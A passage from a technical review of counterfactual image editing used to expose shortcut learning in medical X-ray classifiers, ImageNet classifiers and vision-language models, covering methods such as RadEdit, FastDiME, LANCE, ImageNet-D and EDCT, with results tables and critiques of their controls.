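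### Editing with two masks

In RadEdit, people choose which regions of a picture to change and which to keep by using masks, which are maps that mark part of the picture. To remove a collapsed lung, they cover the collapse with the edit mask and the drain with the keep mask.

The program starts with inversion. It adds noise to the X-ray and records the noisy picture at every step, along with the random numbers the generator would need to get back to the original. It then removes the noise again under the new prompt. At each step, the model makes one noise estimate with the prompt (ε_text) and one without it (ε_free), and RadEdit combines them:

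ε = ε_free + 15 × m_edit × (ε_text − ε_free).

Here m_edit is 1 inside the edit mask and 0 elsewhere. Inside the mask, the program multiplies the prompt's effect by 15. Outside it, the prompt has no direct effect. The program then puts the drain back:

picture = m_keep × recorded picture + (1 − m_keep) × edited picture.

Some of the picture can lie outside both masks. The generator can adjust this area to blend in the edit, but the prompt does not guide those changes. DiffEdit keeps everything outside its single mask unchanged, and it left a dark border when adding a white patch to a lung.

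The keep mask is applied last, so it overrides the other mask wherever the two overlap. A drain often runs through the same space as the leaked air, so a little of the collapse may remain around the tube. RadEdit works only if such overlaps are small. It also can't, for example, enlarge a heart to test how well a model outlines the lungs, because the correct outlines would change too.

Finally, a separate model compares the change in the image with the change in its description, and the program discards images where the two match poorly. Pérez-García and colleagues note that this model may have its own biases.

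### Three tests

The first test, for COVID-19, took all its positive X-rays from one collection, BIMCV, and all its negative ones from another, MIMIC-CXR. The two collections differ in their left and right markers and in how much of the body is visible. The team removed the signs of disease from the marked areas of the positive X-rays and left the rest unchanged. The resulting 2,774 images showed no COVID-19 but still looked like BIMCV images. A classifier that recognised only the collection would score 100% on the original test and 0% on the edited images.

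The second test used 628 edited images that showed a drain but no collapsed lung. In both tests, the team compared a classifier trained on the biased data with a second model trained on better data.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Better | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
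| Collapsed lung | Better | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The correct answer for every edited image is "no disease", so the last column measures only false alarms. A model that never reported disease would score 100%, which is why the accuracy on real images matters too.

The third test used two models that outline the lungs, one trained on a small set of mostly healthy patients and the other on a larger set that included many abnormalities. The team added three abnormalities inside the lung outlines of healthy X-rays, so the original outlines should still have been correct. On the unedited X-rays, the models had Dice scores of 97.4 and 95.5.

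| Added abnormality | Dice points lost, mostly healthy training set | Dice points lost, mixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Pacemaker | 12.4 | 8.2 |
| Consolidation (a filled, white region of lung) | 11.5 | 7.4 |

The first model left the pacemaker outside its outline of the lung. This error is better explained by the small number of X-rays with pacemakers in the model's training data than by a shortcut.

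### What the second model rules out

A low score on edited images could be due to bad edits. The disease might still be visible, or the generator might have left an artifact that the classifier mistook for disease. The second model is a control for this. For COVID-19, it was trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same source, BIMCV. For collapsed lungs, it was trained on a different dataset and was also trained to outline the collapse and the drain separately.

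The second model recognised 81.7% of the edited collapsed-lung images as healthy and also did well on real X-rays. The collapse therefore can't be plainly visible in most of the edited images, and the edits can't have made them unreadable. In the COVID-19 test, the second model did about as well on edited images as on real ones.

An artifact could still affect only the first model. The two models were trained on different images, and in the collapsed-lung test they also had different architectures and training tasks, so a faint trace might change one model's output but not the other's. A more direct control would be to remove the collapse from X-rays that show a collapsed lung but no drain, and that the first model classifies correctly. If the first model then classified the edited X-rays as healthy, the editing alone could not explain its errors, and the drain would be the most likely cause.

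The second model still did 12 points worse on the edited collapsed-lung images than on real ones. The team thinks the model relies slightly on the drain, but traces of the collapse could also explain the gap. The COVID-19 edits change only the marked areas, so the test doesn't show which features outside them, such as the markers or the field of view, the classifier used.

The control is less reassuring for lung outlines. When the team added pacemakers or consolidation, the second model's score fell about two-thirds as much as the first's. These images may be hard to outline, or the edits may have moved the lung borders. Masks clearly help with the borders. When the team added oedema, the second model's Dice score was 93.9 if the edits used masks and about 80 if they used a prompt alone.

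### Adding or removing the suspected shortcut

RadEdit's first two tests remove the disease and leave the shortcut in place. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) does the opposite, using FastDiME, the faster version of DiME from the previous section, to add or remove a pacemaker or a drain while leaving the disease alone. A classifier that recognises the device guides the edit, so the target model doesn't influence it. The method needs no hand-drawn mask because, from about halfway through the edit, it restores the original image wherever little has changed, much as ACE does.

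To check that the test could measure reliance on a shortcut, the team trained three target models for each shortcut. The device was present in 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the disease, and in 0%, 25% or 50% of the others, respectively. At 50%, the device does not help predict the disease. The table shows the average size of the change in predicted probability when FastDiME added or removed the shortcut.

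| Disease and suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler in the picture | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

This control is stronger than RadEdit's in one respect. The three models have the same architecture and receive the same edits, so the increase from right to left must come mainly from their training data. The 50% column shows roughly how much of the change comes from side effects. For pacemakers it is 0.12, so the 75% model's 0.15 looks like weak evidence on its own. Signed averages are clearer. Removing a pacemaker lowered the 75% model's prediction by 0.14 on average but hardly changed the 50% model's.

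The rows aren't comparable with each other because pacemaker edits changed the output of the classifier that guided them by 0.76 on average, and drain edits by only 0.22. Many of the drain edits were apparently incomplete, so the 0.13 may understate how much the target model relied on drains.

FastDiME also needs labels for the device, which datasets often lack. CheXpert, for example, has no labels for drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a workaround, which is to train a drain detector on a small labelled subset and then use only the X-rays on which the detector is most confident.

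Some shortcuts affect the whole picture, so no mask can isolate them. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, tested one such shortcut, whether the X-ray was taken from the front or from behind. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, each on data with a stronger correlation between fluid and view than the last. When a generator switched the view, the share of predictions that flipped rose from 11% for the unbiased classifier to 47% for the most biased one. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so it did little to reveal the shortcut. Adding view-switched X-rays to the training data kept the flip rate close to that of the unbiased classifier.

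Xing and colleagues also compared ways of adding or removing the fluid itself. A separate classifier still recognised the patient's recorded sex in only 68.0% of cases after editing with SDXL, an image generator guided by text alone, compared with 97.2% after editing with RadEdit and a mask. The team also reduced entanglement without a mask, by replacing the text input of RadEdit's generator with separate inputs for fluid, view, sex and age. The classifier then recognised the recorded sex in 97.6% of cases. This version made the requested change more often than masked RadEdit (68.2% against 56.6%), but altered the rest of the picture more.

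### One disease as a shortcut for another

Many chest X-ray models report a dozen or more findings at once. Sick patients often have several of these, so a model could treat signs of one disease as evidence of another. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by adding a single disease to a normal X-ray.

RoentMod edits a chest X-ray according to a text prompt such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). It uses RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had adapted to chest X-rays. Editing uses no masks and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

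A radiologist and a trainee each examined 400 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts. They found 93% of the images realistic. The requested disease was visible in 89 to 99% of cases for six of the eight diseases. The figures for emphysema and lung nodules were 76% and 70%, and the team dropped both from the later tests. The readers saw no real X-rays, so we don't know how often they would have called a real one unrealistic.

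The prompts also added signs they didn't mention. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images generated for oedema, which makes medical sense because heart trouble often causes oedema. But it also appeared in 35 to 50% of the images for each other disease.

The team then tested four existing models. They converted each output to a percentile of the model's usual scores and measured how far it rose after the edit. All four gave higher scores to diseases the prompt had not mentioned. For example, adding a lung mass raised the other diseases' scores by 20 to 58 percentile points in Ark+, a large open model.

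Some of these increases may have been correct, since many of the hearts did look enlarged. The generator may have caused others. The team compared real X-rays with generated copies, and both large general-purpose models tended to report oedema whichever disease the team had added. We would expect this if the generator made lungs look slightly hazy. A copy made with a prompt for a normal chest would have been a better baseline than the real X-ray. The results therefore suggest that the models confuse diseases, but don't show how much.

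Cooke and colleagues also trained their own model on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. Its AUC for oedema was 0.96 on X-rays from the same collection as the real training images and 0.77 on X-rays from CheXpert. An existing model trained on the same real collection scored 0.77 and 0.72, respectively. Removing a shortcut may not explain all of the improvement, because RoentGen had been trained on another hospital's X-rays and could pass on some information from them. The new model also tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, probably because each synthetic X-ray showed a single added disease.

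### Do edited X-rays predict real failures?

CANDID-PTX had only 16 real cases, too few to check RadEdit's result well. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested a change for which real images are plentiful. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, half on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and half on X-rays from another's. They then used a generator to make the test X-rays look as if they came from the other manufacturer's scanner, and compared the classifiers' results on these images with their results on real X-rays from that scanner.

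The change in performance on altered images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on real ones, compared with at most 0.30 for simple alterations such as sharpening. Part of the 0.93 comes from the difference between the two groups of nine classifiers, because performance fell in one group and rose in the other. The rank correlation was 0.49, and correctly predicting which group would rise and which would fall would by itself give about 0.53. The test therefore seems good at predicting whether a new scanner will reduce performance, but not which of several similar classifiers will lose the most. The generator also needs training images from the new scanner, although they don't need diagnoses.

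In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026), two readers who didn't know which method had made each image found unintended changes in 7.1% of RadEdit's edits. If the rate was similar in the original tests, such changes were too rare to explain a fall in accuracy from 93% to 18%.

Afaq and Raza's own editor predicts its masks, so nobody has to draw them. They trained it on pairs of X-rays of the same patient in which a disease had changed but no new change to a medical device was recorded, which should help it separate disease from devices. The readers found unintended changes in 1.7% of its edits, and in a larger test, devices remained intact in 476 of 480 edits. Afaq and Raza did not use the editor to look for shortcuts.

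Drains still appear to influence newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) examines MedCLIP, a model that links X-rays with text, by attaching small classifiers to its internal layers. On real X-rays without a collapsed lung, the classifiers on later layers gave higher confidence scores for a collapse when a drain was present. But patients with drains may have had a recent collapse that left other traces on the X-ray, so editing only the drain would be a better test.

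## Can text prompts produce a whole test set for an image classifier?

Each chest X-ray test needed a suspected shortcut, such as a drain, and a generator trained to produce X-rays. For everyday photographs, general-purpose generators such as Stable Diffusion can produce images of most things people can describe. Changing the scene takes only a few words in the prompt, so one program can try hundreds of changes on many kinds of object.

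A tester can use those words to edit a real photograph and compare the classifier's answers before and after, as in the earlier sections. The tester can also generate a new picture from a prompt alone, such as "a photo of a fly on a flower". This requires no photographs, and the prompt supplies the label. But a new picture has no original to compare it with, so the tester can compare only averages, here the error rate for flies on flowers and the rate for flies in general. If adding "on a flower" also changes the species of fly or its distance from the camera, those changes affect the comparison too.

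### Editing a photograph through its caption

Prabhu and colleagues took the editing approach in LANCE, the 2023 system from the first section. It changes one of five elements of a photograph's caption and redraws the photograph to match. A model called BLIP-2 writes the original caption, which has at least 20 words. LANCE discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the photograph's label. This should stop an edit from turning the dog into a cat in a photograph labeled "dog".

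During inversion, the next step, small errors build up, partly because the caption has a stronger influence when the diffusion model draws than when it works backwards. Like RadEdit's generator, LANCE's makes one noise estimate with the caption and one with an empty prompt. LANCE corrects the errors by adjusting the empty prompt's code, ∅ₖ, at every step k to minimise

‖ zₖ₋₁ − S(ẑₖ, ∅ₖ, c) ‖².

Here S removes a little noise from the current picture ẑₖ, guided by the caption c, and zₖ₋₁ is the noisy picture LANCE recorded at that stage while working backwards.

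LANCE then swaps in the new caption and tries six settings for how long to reuse the original picture's attention maps. To check the results, it compares CLIP's codes for the old and new pictures (I and I′) and captions (T and T′). The picture should have changed in the same direction as the caption:

agreement = (I′ − I) · (T′ − T) / ( ‖I′ − I‖ × ‖T′ − T‖ ).

LANCE discards edits with low agreement, as well as pictures that still fit the old caption better than the new one.

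The team tested LANCE on 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes where classifiers were known to rely heavily on context. Of the edited images, 781 passed the checks.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Plain reconstructions | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edits that replace a random word | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
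| LANCE edits | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

To find shortcuts in individual classes, the team grouped similar word changes and looked for groups that strongly affected ResNet-50's confidence. Its predictions of "dog sled" depended on the breed of dog. When an edit turned the huskies in one photograph into schnauzers, the classifier no longer recognised the sled, and its confidence also fell for other breeds that commonly pull sleds. A sled behind schnauzers is still a dog sled, so this looks like a shortcut. Predictions of "howler monkey" also depended on the colour of the background, and those of "seat belt" on the type of vehicle. The team did not check these findings on new photographs.

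### How much of the drop comes from shortcuts?

Label errors could explain a large part of the average drop. The raters judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% of edited images no longer show the labelled object, and ResNet-50 would normally have got about 80% of them right, then getting them all wrong would lower its accuracy by 4 points, out of a total drop of 5.8. For CLIP, the same calculation gives 2.8 points out of 8.0. These estimates may be too high, since some of the raters' doubts may have been mistaken, or too low, since the raters saw only 50 images and the true error rate could be above 5%.

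The mix of classes also changed, because LANCE produced many more usable edits for some classes, such as "swimming cap", than for others, such as "hockey puck". Suppose a classifier scores 90% on one class and 60% on another. Its overall accuracy is 75% with equal numbers of images from each class, but 70% with twice as many from the harder class, even if the edits have no effect. "Swimming cap" was one of the hardest classes among the edited images, so the uneven mix may have increased the reported drop in accuracy.

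The random-word edits are a better control than plain reconstruction because they redraw the photograph to fit a different caption. ResNet-50 lost only about one point to them, so most of its drop is specific to LANCE's more deliberate edits. But CLIP lost 6.1 points to random words and only another 1.9 to LANCE. Its losses are therefore poor evidence of a weakness to the five kinds of change that LANCE makes, though they aren't necessarily artifacts, since random words can also introduce changes that matter.

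Background edits affected the classifiers most, but raters gave them the lowest marks for making the requested change (3.3 out of 5) because they sometimes altered the wrong part of the picture. Some other edits introduced stereotypes. These problems make the average drop hard to interpret. The most useful results are specific leads, such as the dog breeds, which someone can check with a few dozen photographs.

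### Editing with outlines instead of words

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) also edited real photographs for *ImageNet-E*, but used outlines of the objects instead of captions. They took 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes and made 11 versions of each, 47,872 images in all. Their program shrinks, moves or rotates an animal by cutting it out, filling the hole and putting the altered animal back, while a diffusion model blends it into the scene. The program changes the background by steering the diffusion model towards busier or plainer textures, without altering the animal.

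Busier backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on average. As a control, the team added noise to the background and then removed the noise without any steering, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points for every classifier except CLIP. The background therefore seems to matter, although a busy one can hide the animal as well as mislead the classifier.

Shrinking the animals to 5% of the picture lowered accuracy by 18.3 points on average, but small animals are harder to see. The position results also include this size effect. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 26.5 points when the team shrank the animals to 5% and then moved them to random places, but shrinking alone accounted for 21.3 of those points, so moving them added only about five.

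Li and colleagues did not look for the same failures in new photographs, but they retrained ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 77.5% to 79.0%. The gain would make sense if the background had been causing real errors, but more varied training images often improve accuracy for other reasons too.

### Flies on flowers

Outlines and captions both require a photograph to start from. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, worked from prompts alone, and had a program propose the changes. Google's Imagen generates pictures of a class, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". A captioning model describes the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and Imagen draws new pictures from those descriptions. A description z of a class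 y points to a weakness if

P(error | z, y) > P(error | y).

The program then shortens the description to find the part responsible. For ResNet-50, it produced these results:

| Prompt | Any error | Specific error |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | "Bee": 0.0014% |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | "Bee": 0.72% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | "Chainlink fence": 0.00047% |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 6.31% | "Chainlink fence": 1.73% |
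| Persian cat | 0.11% | "Snow leopard": 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.64% | "Snow leopard": 0.0032% |

The flower makes the classifier about 500 times as likely to answer "bee", but the ratio is this large mainly because the error almost never occurred without the flower. Estimating such rare errors takes a huge number of pictures, and the team generated 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats for the baseline alone.

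The flower looks like a shortcut, but the longer prompt may have changed the insect as well as its surroundings, since many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which look like bees. The crayfish result may also have less to do with shortcuts than with deciding which of two things in the picture to name.

The search can also miss stronger effects. When the team tried cats walking in snow, the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as it did with the green background the search had found.

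Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with another generator, DALL·E 2, using 30 pictures per prompt. Adding the flower raised the number of fly pictures that ResNet-50 classified as bees from zero to nine, so the effect isn't specific to Imagen.

For real photographs, they took 30 results from each of four Google image searches. Adding "on flower" to the search raised the number of "bee" errors from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of "chainlink fence" errors from zero to four. If the flower made no difference, both "bee" errors would fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time. If the net made no difference, all four "chainlink fence" errors would fall in the net group about one time in 18. The photographs therefore give some support to the crayfish result and very little to the fly result.

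### Empty plates

A prompt can also make a harmless change seem to cause a classifier to fail. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. But most plates in ImageNet have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were nearly always empty, whether or not the prompt mentioned grass.

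To fix this, the team used textual inversion, which adds a new "word" to the generator's vocabulary, to capture what plates look like in ImageNet. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, until they best help the generator remove noise from real ImageNet photographs of plates. The team learned one word for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

With the new word for "plate", the classifier's accuracy was 90% on ordinary generated plates, 75% on plates in grass and 6% on empty plates. The classifier evidently relied much more on food than on the table, much as the classifier in the rendered tests relied on coffee to recognise a mug. The team then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and the results supported this explanation. They took only a few photographs, but this is a better check than most prompt-based tests receive, because it separated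 the effect of the food from the effect of the table.

Vendrow and colleagues generated test images for 23 changes of background, weather, lighting, colour and style. They used CLIP to remove pictures that did not seem to show both the object and the requested change. About 80% of the pictures of objects "in the grass" passed, but only 30% of the pictures that added a person did. Classifiers that did better on ordinary generated images also tended to do better on new backgrounds, but this relationship was much weaker for unusual lighting.

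### Keeping only the failures

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate images combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Some scenes were odd, such as a bench in a swimming pool, but the prompts alone produced an easy test. A large version of CLIP recognised 94 to 96% of the objects, compared with 74.6% on real ImageNet photographs.

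The team made the test set harder by keeping only pictures that four chosen models all got wrong. People then removed the unclear ones, leaving 4,835. ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on these pictures, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet photographs, and a smaller CLIP model scored 21.9%, compared with 68.0%.

These drops come largely from how Zhang and colleagues selected the images. When they selected real ImageNet photographs in the same way, the smaller CLIP scored even lower, at 11.1%. Generated failures therefore carry over from one model to another, as failures on photographs do. But the team did not take matching photographs, so the results don't show that a classifier that mistakes the generated bench for swimming trunks would make the same mistake with a photograph of a bench in a pool.

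Some indirect evidence suggests that the generated pictures resemble real ones in useful ways. Training a small classifier on the easier generated pictures raised its accuracy from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and places. Extra training on ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy only to 24.8%.

### Test sets from 2025 and 2026

The earlier prompt-based tests either add snow to a scene or leave it out. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, made the amount adjustable. For each class and each kind of change, they trained a small set of adjustments Δ to Stable Diffusion's internal numbers θ, then generated pictures with

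θ′ = θ + s × Δ,

where a larger s means more snow. The result is a set of 192,168 pictures covering 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes of weather or style, on which the team tested more than 40 classifiers.

The ranking of the classifiers sometimes depended on s. With a painting style, for example, one vision transformer did better than other classifiers at low strength and worse at high strength. With a cartoon style, many classifiers failed suddenly at about s = 1.5. The team suggests that they may have started predicting "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class and arguably a reasonable answer.

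Dünkel and colleagues also tested CLIP as a filter on hand-labelled pictures. A filter that used only CLIP's match between picture and text caught 90% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object, but threw out 36% of the good ones. Many of the good pictures it threw out were hard for classifiers, so the filter made classifiers look more robust than they were. A combined filter, which also compared each picture with its unaltered version, caught 88% of the bad pictures and threw out 12% of the good ones.

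The team compared the generated pictures with OOD-CV, a collection that includes real photographs taken in rain, snow and fog. A ResNet-50 trained on that collection did better on the generated weather than on the real weather, even at the highest strength tested. The team thinks this is because the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise. The generated weather may also be easier to classify. Either way, good results on generated weather don't guarantee good results on real weather.

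Newer image editors can follow an instruction directly. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses one to turn unsafe images into safe ones, deliberately changing the correct label. Its method is similar to LANCE's, but the final check involves listing facts about the original picture and determining which of them the instruction should change. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), which concerns models that answer in words, also has the editor redraw the unaltered pictures, so that all the test images come from the same generator.

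Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, used three recent generators, FLUX.2, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image, to make 60,000 small pictures in the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They tested 17 classifiers trained on the real photographs. The best, a Swin transformer, scored 98.8% on real photographs and 96.9% on generated ones, while ResNet-50 fell from 93.7% to 84.7%. Seven of the eight networks first trained on ImageNet lost 1.8 to 4.3 points, and the seven trained directly for CIFAR-10 lost 7.4 to 9.1. Khan and colleagues built the set mainly to help detect AI-generated images. Its overall scores measure the gap between real and generated pictures, which includes the generators' smoother textures, and don't identify a shortcut.

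That test used new generators but mostly older classifier designs. The ImageNet-D scores also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones. Newer models have clearly improved, at least on real photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its general-purpose image model scored 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor, DINOv2.

Better generators do not necessarily make better tests. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained a separate ResNet-50 on pictures from each of 13 generators. The one trained on Qwen's pictures scored 97.9% on new pictures from Qwen but only 9.9% on real photographs. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older generator, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. Newer generators seem to draw each class more uniformly, which makes the classes easier to tell apart. In the 2022 search, ResNet-50 similarly failed on 8% of real flies but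 only 0.48% of Imagen's. A high score on pictures from plain prompts is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do well on real photographs.

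## Do vision-language models use the image details they cite?

An image classifier returns only a label, so the tester has to guess which detail of a picture to change. A vision-language model can also explain its answer, and the explanation suggests what to edit. If a model answers "rugby" for a photograph and cites the ball's oval shape, the tester can make the ball round and ask again. The model should then change its answer or give a different reason. In one published example, a model still answered "rugby" and cited the ball's oval shape.

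### Editing the evidence

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated version of this procedure, called EDCT. The target model answers a question about a photograph and then explains its answer. A language model picks out the two most important visual details in the explanation and writes an editing instruction for each. An image editor, either FLUX.2 Max or Gemini 3 Pro Image, makes the changes one after the other. After each edit, the target model answers and explains again.

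Before each new question, a program checks whether the edit changed the right part of the picture. One model finds the object named in the instruction and another outlines it, which gives a mask. If the edit added an object, the mask comes from the edited picture, because the original doesn't contain the object. The program lines up the two pictures and marks every pixel whose colour or surrounding pattern has clearly changed. The edit passes if

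changed share inside the mask > 10%, and changed share outside the mask < 30%.

A failed edit gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. The program discards the rest.

The language model that picked out the details then gives two marks, each 0 or 1. One is for whether the new answer fits the edited picture, and the other is for whether the new explanation relies only on things that are still there. The score for an edit is the product of the two. The answer doesn't always have to change. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still answer "car" when the headlights are gone, but it must stop citing the headlights.

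The test uses 300 photographs with questions: 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about spatial positions. The scores in this table are averages after the first edit, except for the overall score, which covers both edits.

| Target model | Answer mark | Explanation mark | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
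| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Every model did worse on explanations than on answers, so some must have corrected the answer while still citing the old evidence. The scores are too rough to rank models with similar results. Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.04 over five runs, and it fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B for both judging and picking out the details. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

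### What the automatic check can miss

The check measures where pixels changed but not what they now show, and its limits are loose. If the mask covers a tenth of the picture, an edit can pass when the changed pixels inside the mask make up just over 1% of the whole picture and those outside make up almost 27%. The judge sees only the editing instructions, not the picture. If the editor gave the rugby ball a soccer pattern but left it oval, a model that answered "rugby" might well be right and still score zero.

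Two people reviewed 128 edits. One agreed with the automatic check on whether an edit was valid in 90% of cases, and the other in 95%. On the 100 edits that both could score, they agreed with each other 88% of the time, and EDCT agreed with each of them about as often. Bad edits therefore probably don't explain most of the failures, although the review covered only one target model and one editor.

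A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because a model could choose its answer for some other reason and then describe whatever ball it sees. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. Editing details that the model did not cite would also help. If those edits changed the answer just as often, we would learn little from the explanation about what the model uses. EDCT also can't find an influence that the explanation leaves out, a problem that also arises with text-only models.

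A failure can have three causes. If a model still reports an oval ball, it may not have detected the new shape, or it may have detected it but relied on a learned association between rugby and oval balls. The editor may also have left the ball oval. The human review addresses this last possibility, but EDCT cannot distinguish between the first two.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on pictures for which the expected answer is wrong. They added a leg to 91 animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row to a chessboard, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They also altered flags, chess positions and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

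Five models tested in spring 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the ones expected for the unaltered pictures. Yes-or-no questions about illusions raised the average accuracy, because the models scored about 51% on them, roughly what guessing would give. The average for the six counting tasks was 11.4%, and for animals 2.1%.

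These figures are now out of date. GPT-5 scored 30.72% later in 2025, and *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a large improvement even if the two evaluations didn't use exactly the same questions. The illusion result is probably out of date too. In 2025, four of the five models usually gave the textbook answer even when the drawing had been altered to make that answer wrong. But *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) found that current Gemini, Opus and Sol models were rarely fooled by ten types of illusion.

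Recent models still have this weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 22.3% on *SABRE*'s own 600 generated images, though these were designed to expose blind spots. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The models answered without extended reasoning. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points.

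### Suspicious cues from real mistakes

Images of dogs with an extra leg show that a model's expectations can override what is visible, but such dogs are rare in real photographs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from mistakes on real photographs instead. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrongly. It then reviewed these mistakes and attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading cue, and people agreed in 194 cases. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining.

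To check each suspected cue, the team used Stable Diffusion to generate ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a cue if at least one of three models scored 30 or more points lower on the pictures that contained it. This left 124 cues.

That filter is a useful check on people's guesses, but ten pictures is a small sample. If a cue has no effect and a model is right half the time with or without it, the model would still get at least three fewer pictures right with the cue about 13% of the time. With three models that err independently, about a third of such harmless cues would pass. Since 64% of the suspected cues passed, most of those that passed probably do mislead some model, but some probably don't.

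On the original photographs, all 15 models the team tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best scored 37.9%, compared with a range of 64% to 85% across the models on ordinary questions. GPT-4o's 15.3% is low mainly because the team started from its mistakes. The other models' scores are better evidence that the cues mislead models in general, though a question that one model gets wrong is likely to be hard for others. On the generated pictures with the cue, scores ranged from 23% to 51%.

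The newest models in this test were o3 and o4-mini, from spring 2025, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Newer models may not do better. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) altered the objects that usually appear alongside something in a picture, and found that some newer models depended on those objects more than older ones did.

Training on the generated pictures raised one small model's accuracy on cues it had not seen from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points. In every training picture with a cue, the answer the cue suggested was wrong. The model may therefore have learned partly to avoid the obvious answer, which would explain why it did worse when the obvious answer was right.

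### Telling the three causes apart

Failed edits are the easiest cause of wrong answers to rule out, because people can check the pictures. When Vo and colleagues asked an image generator for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. Without human review, the test would have marked the correct answer, "four", as a mistake, so they reviewed every generated picture. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time. The team also drew the flags and game boards with ordinary code instead of an image generator, and the 2025 models did badly on those too.

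Telling whether a wrong answer comes from poor perception or from expectation is harder. In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual count, so most of the errors weren't random miscounts. But a model that failed to see an added fifth leg would also answer "four".

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an animal had four legs or five from the internal numbers of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time using the output of the part that processes images, and 89.1% using the last layer of the part that produces text. The full model was right 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Information about the number of legs therefore seems to have reached the last layer without affecting the answer.

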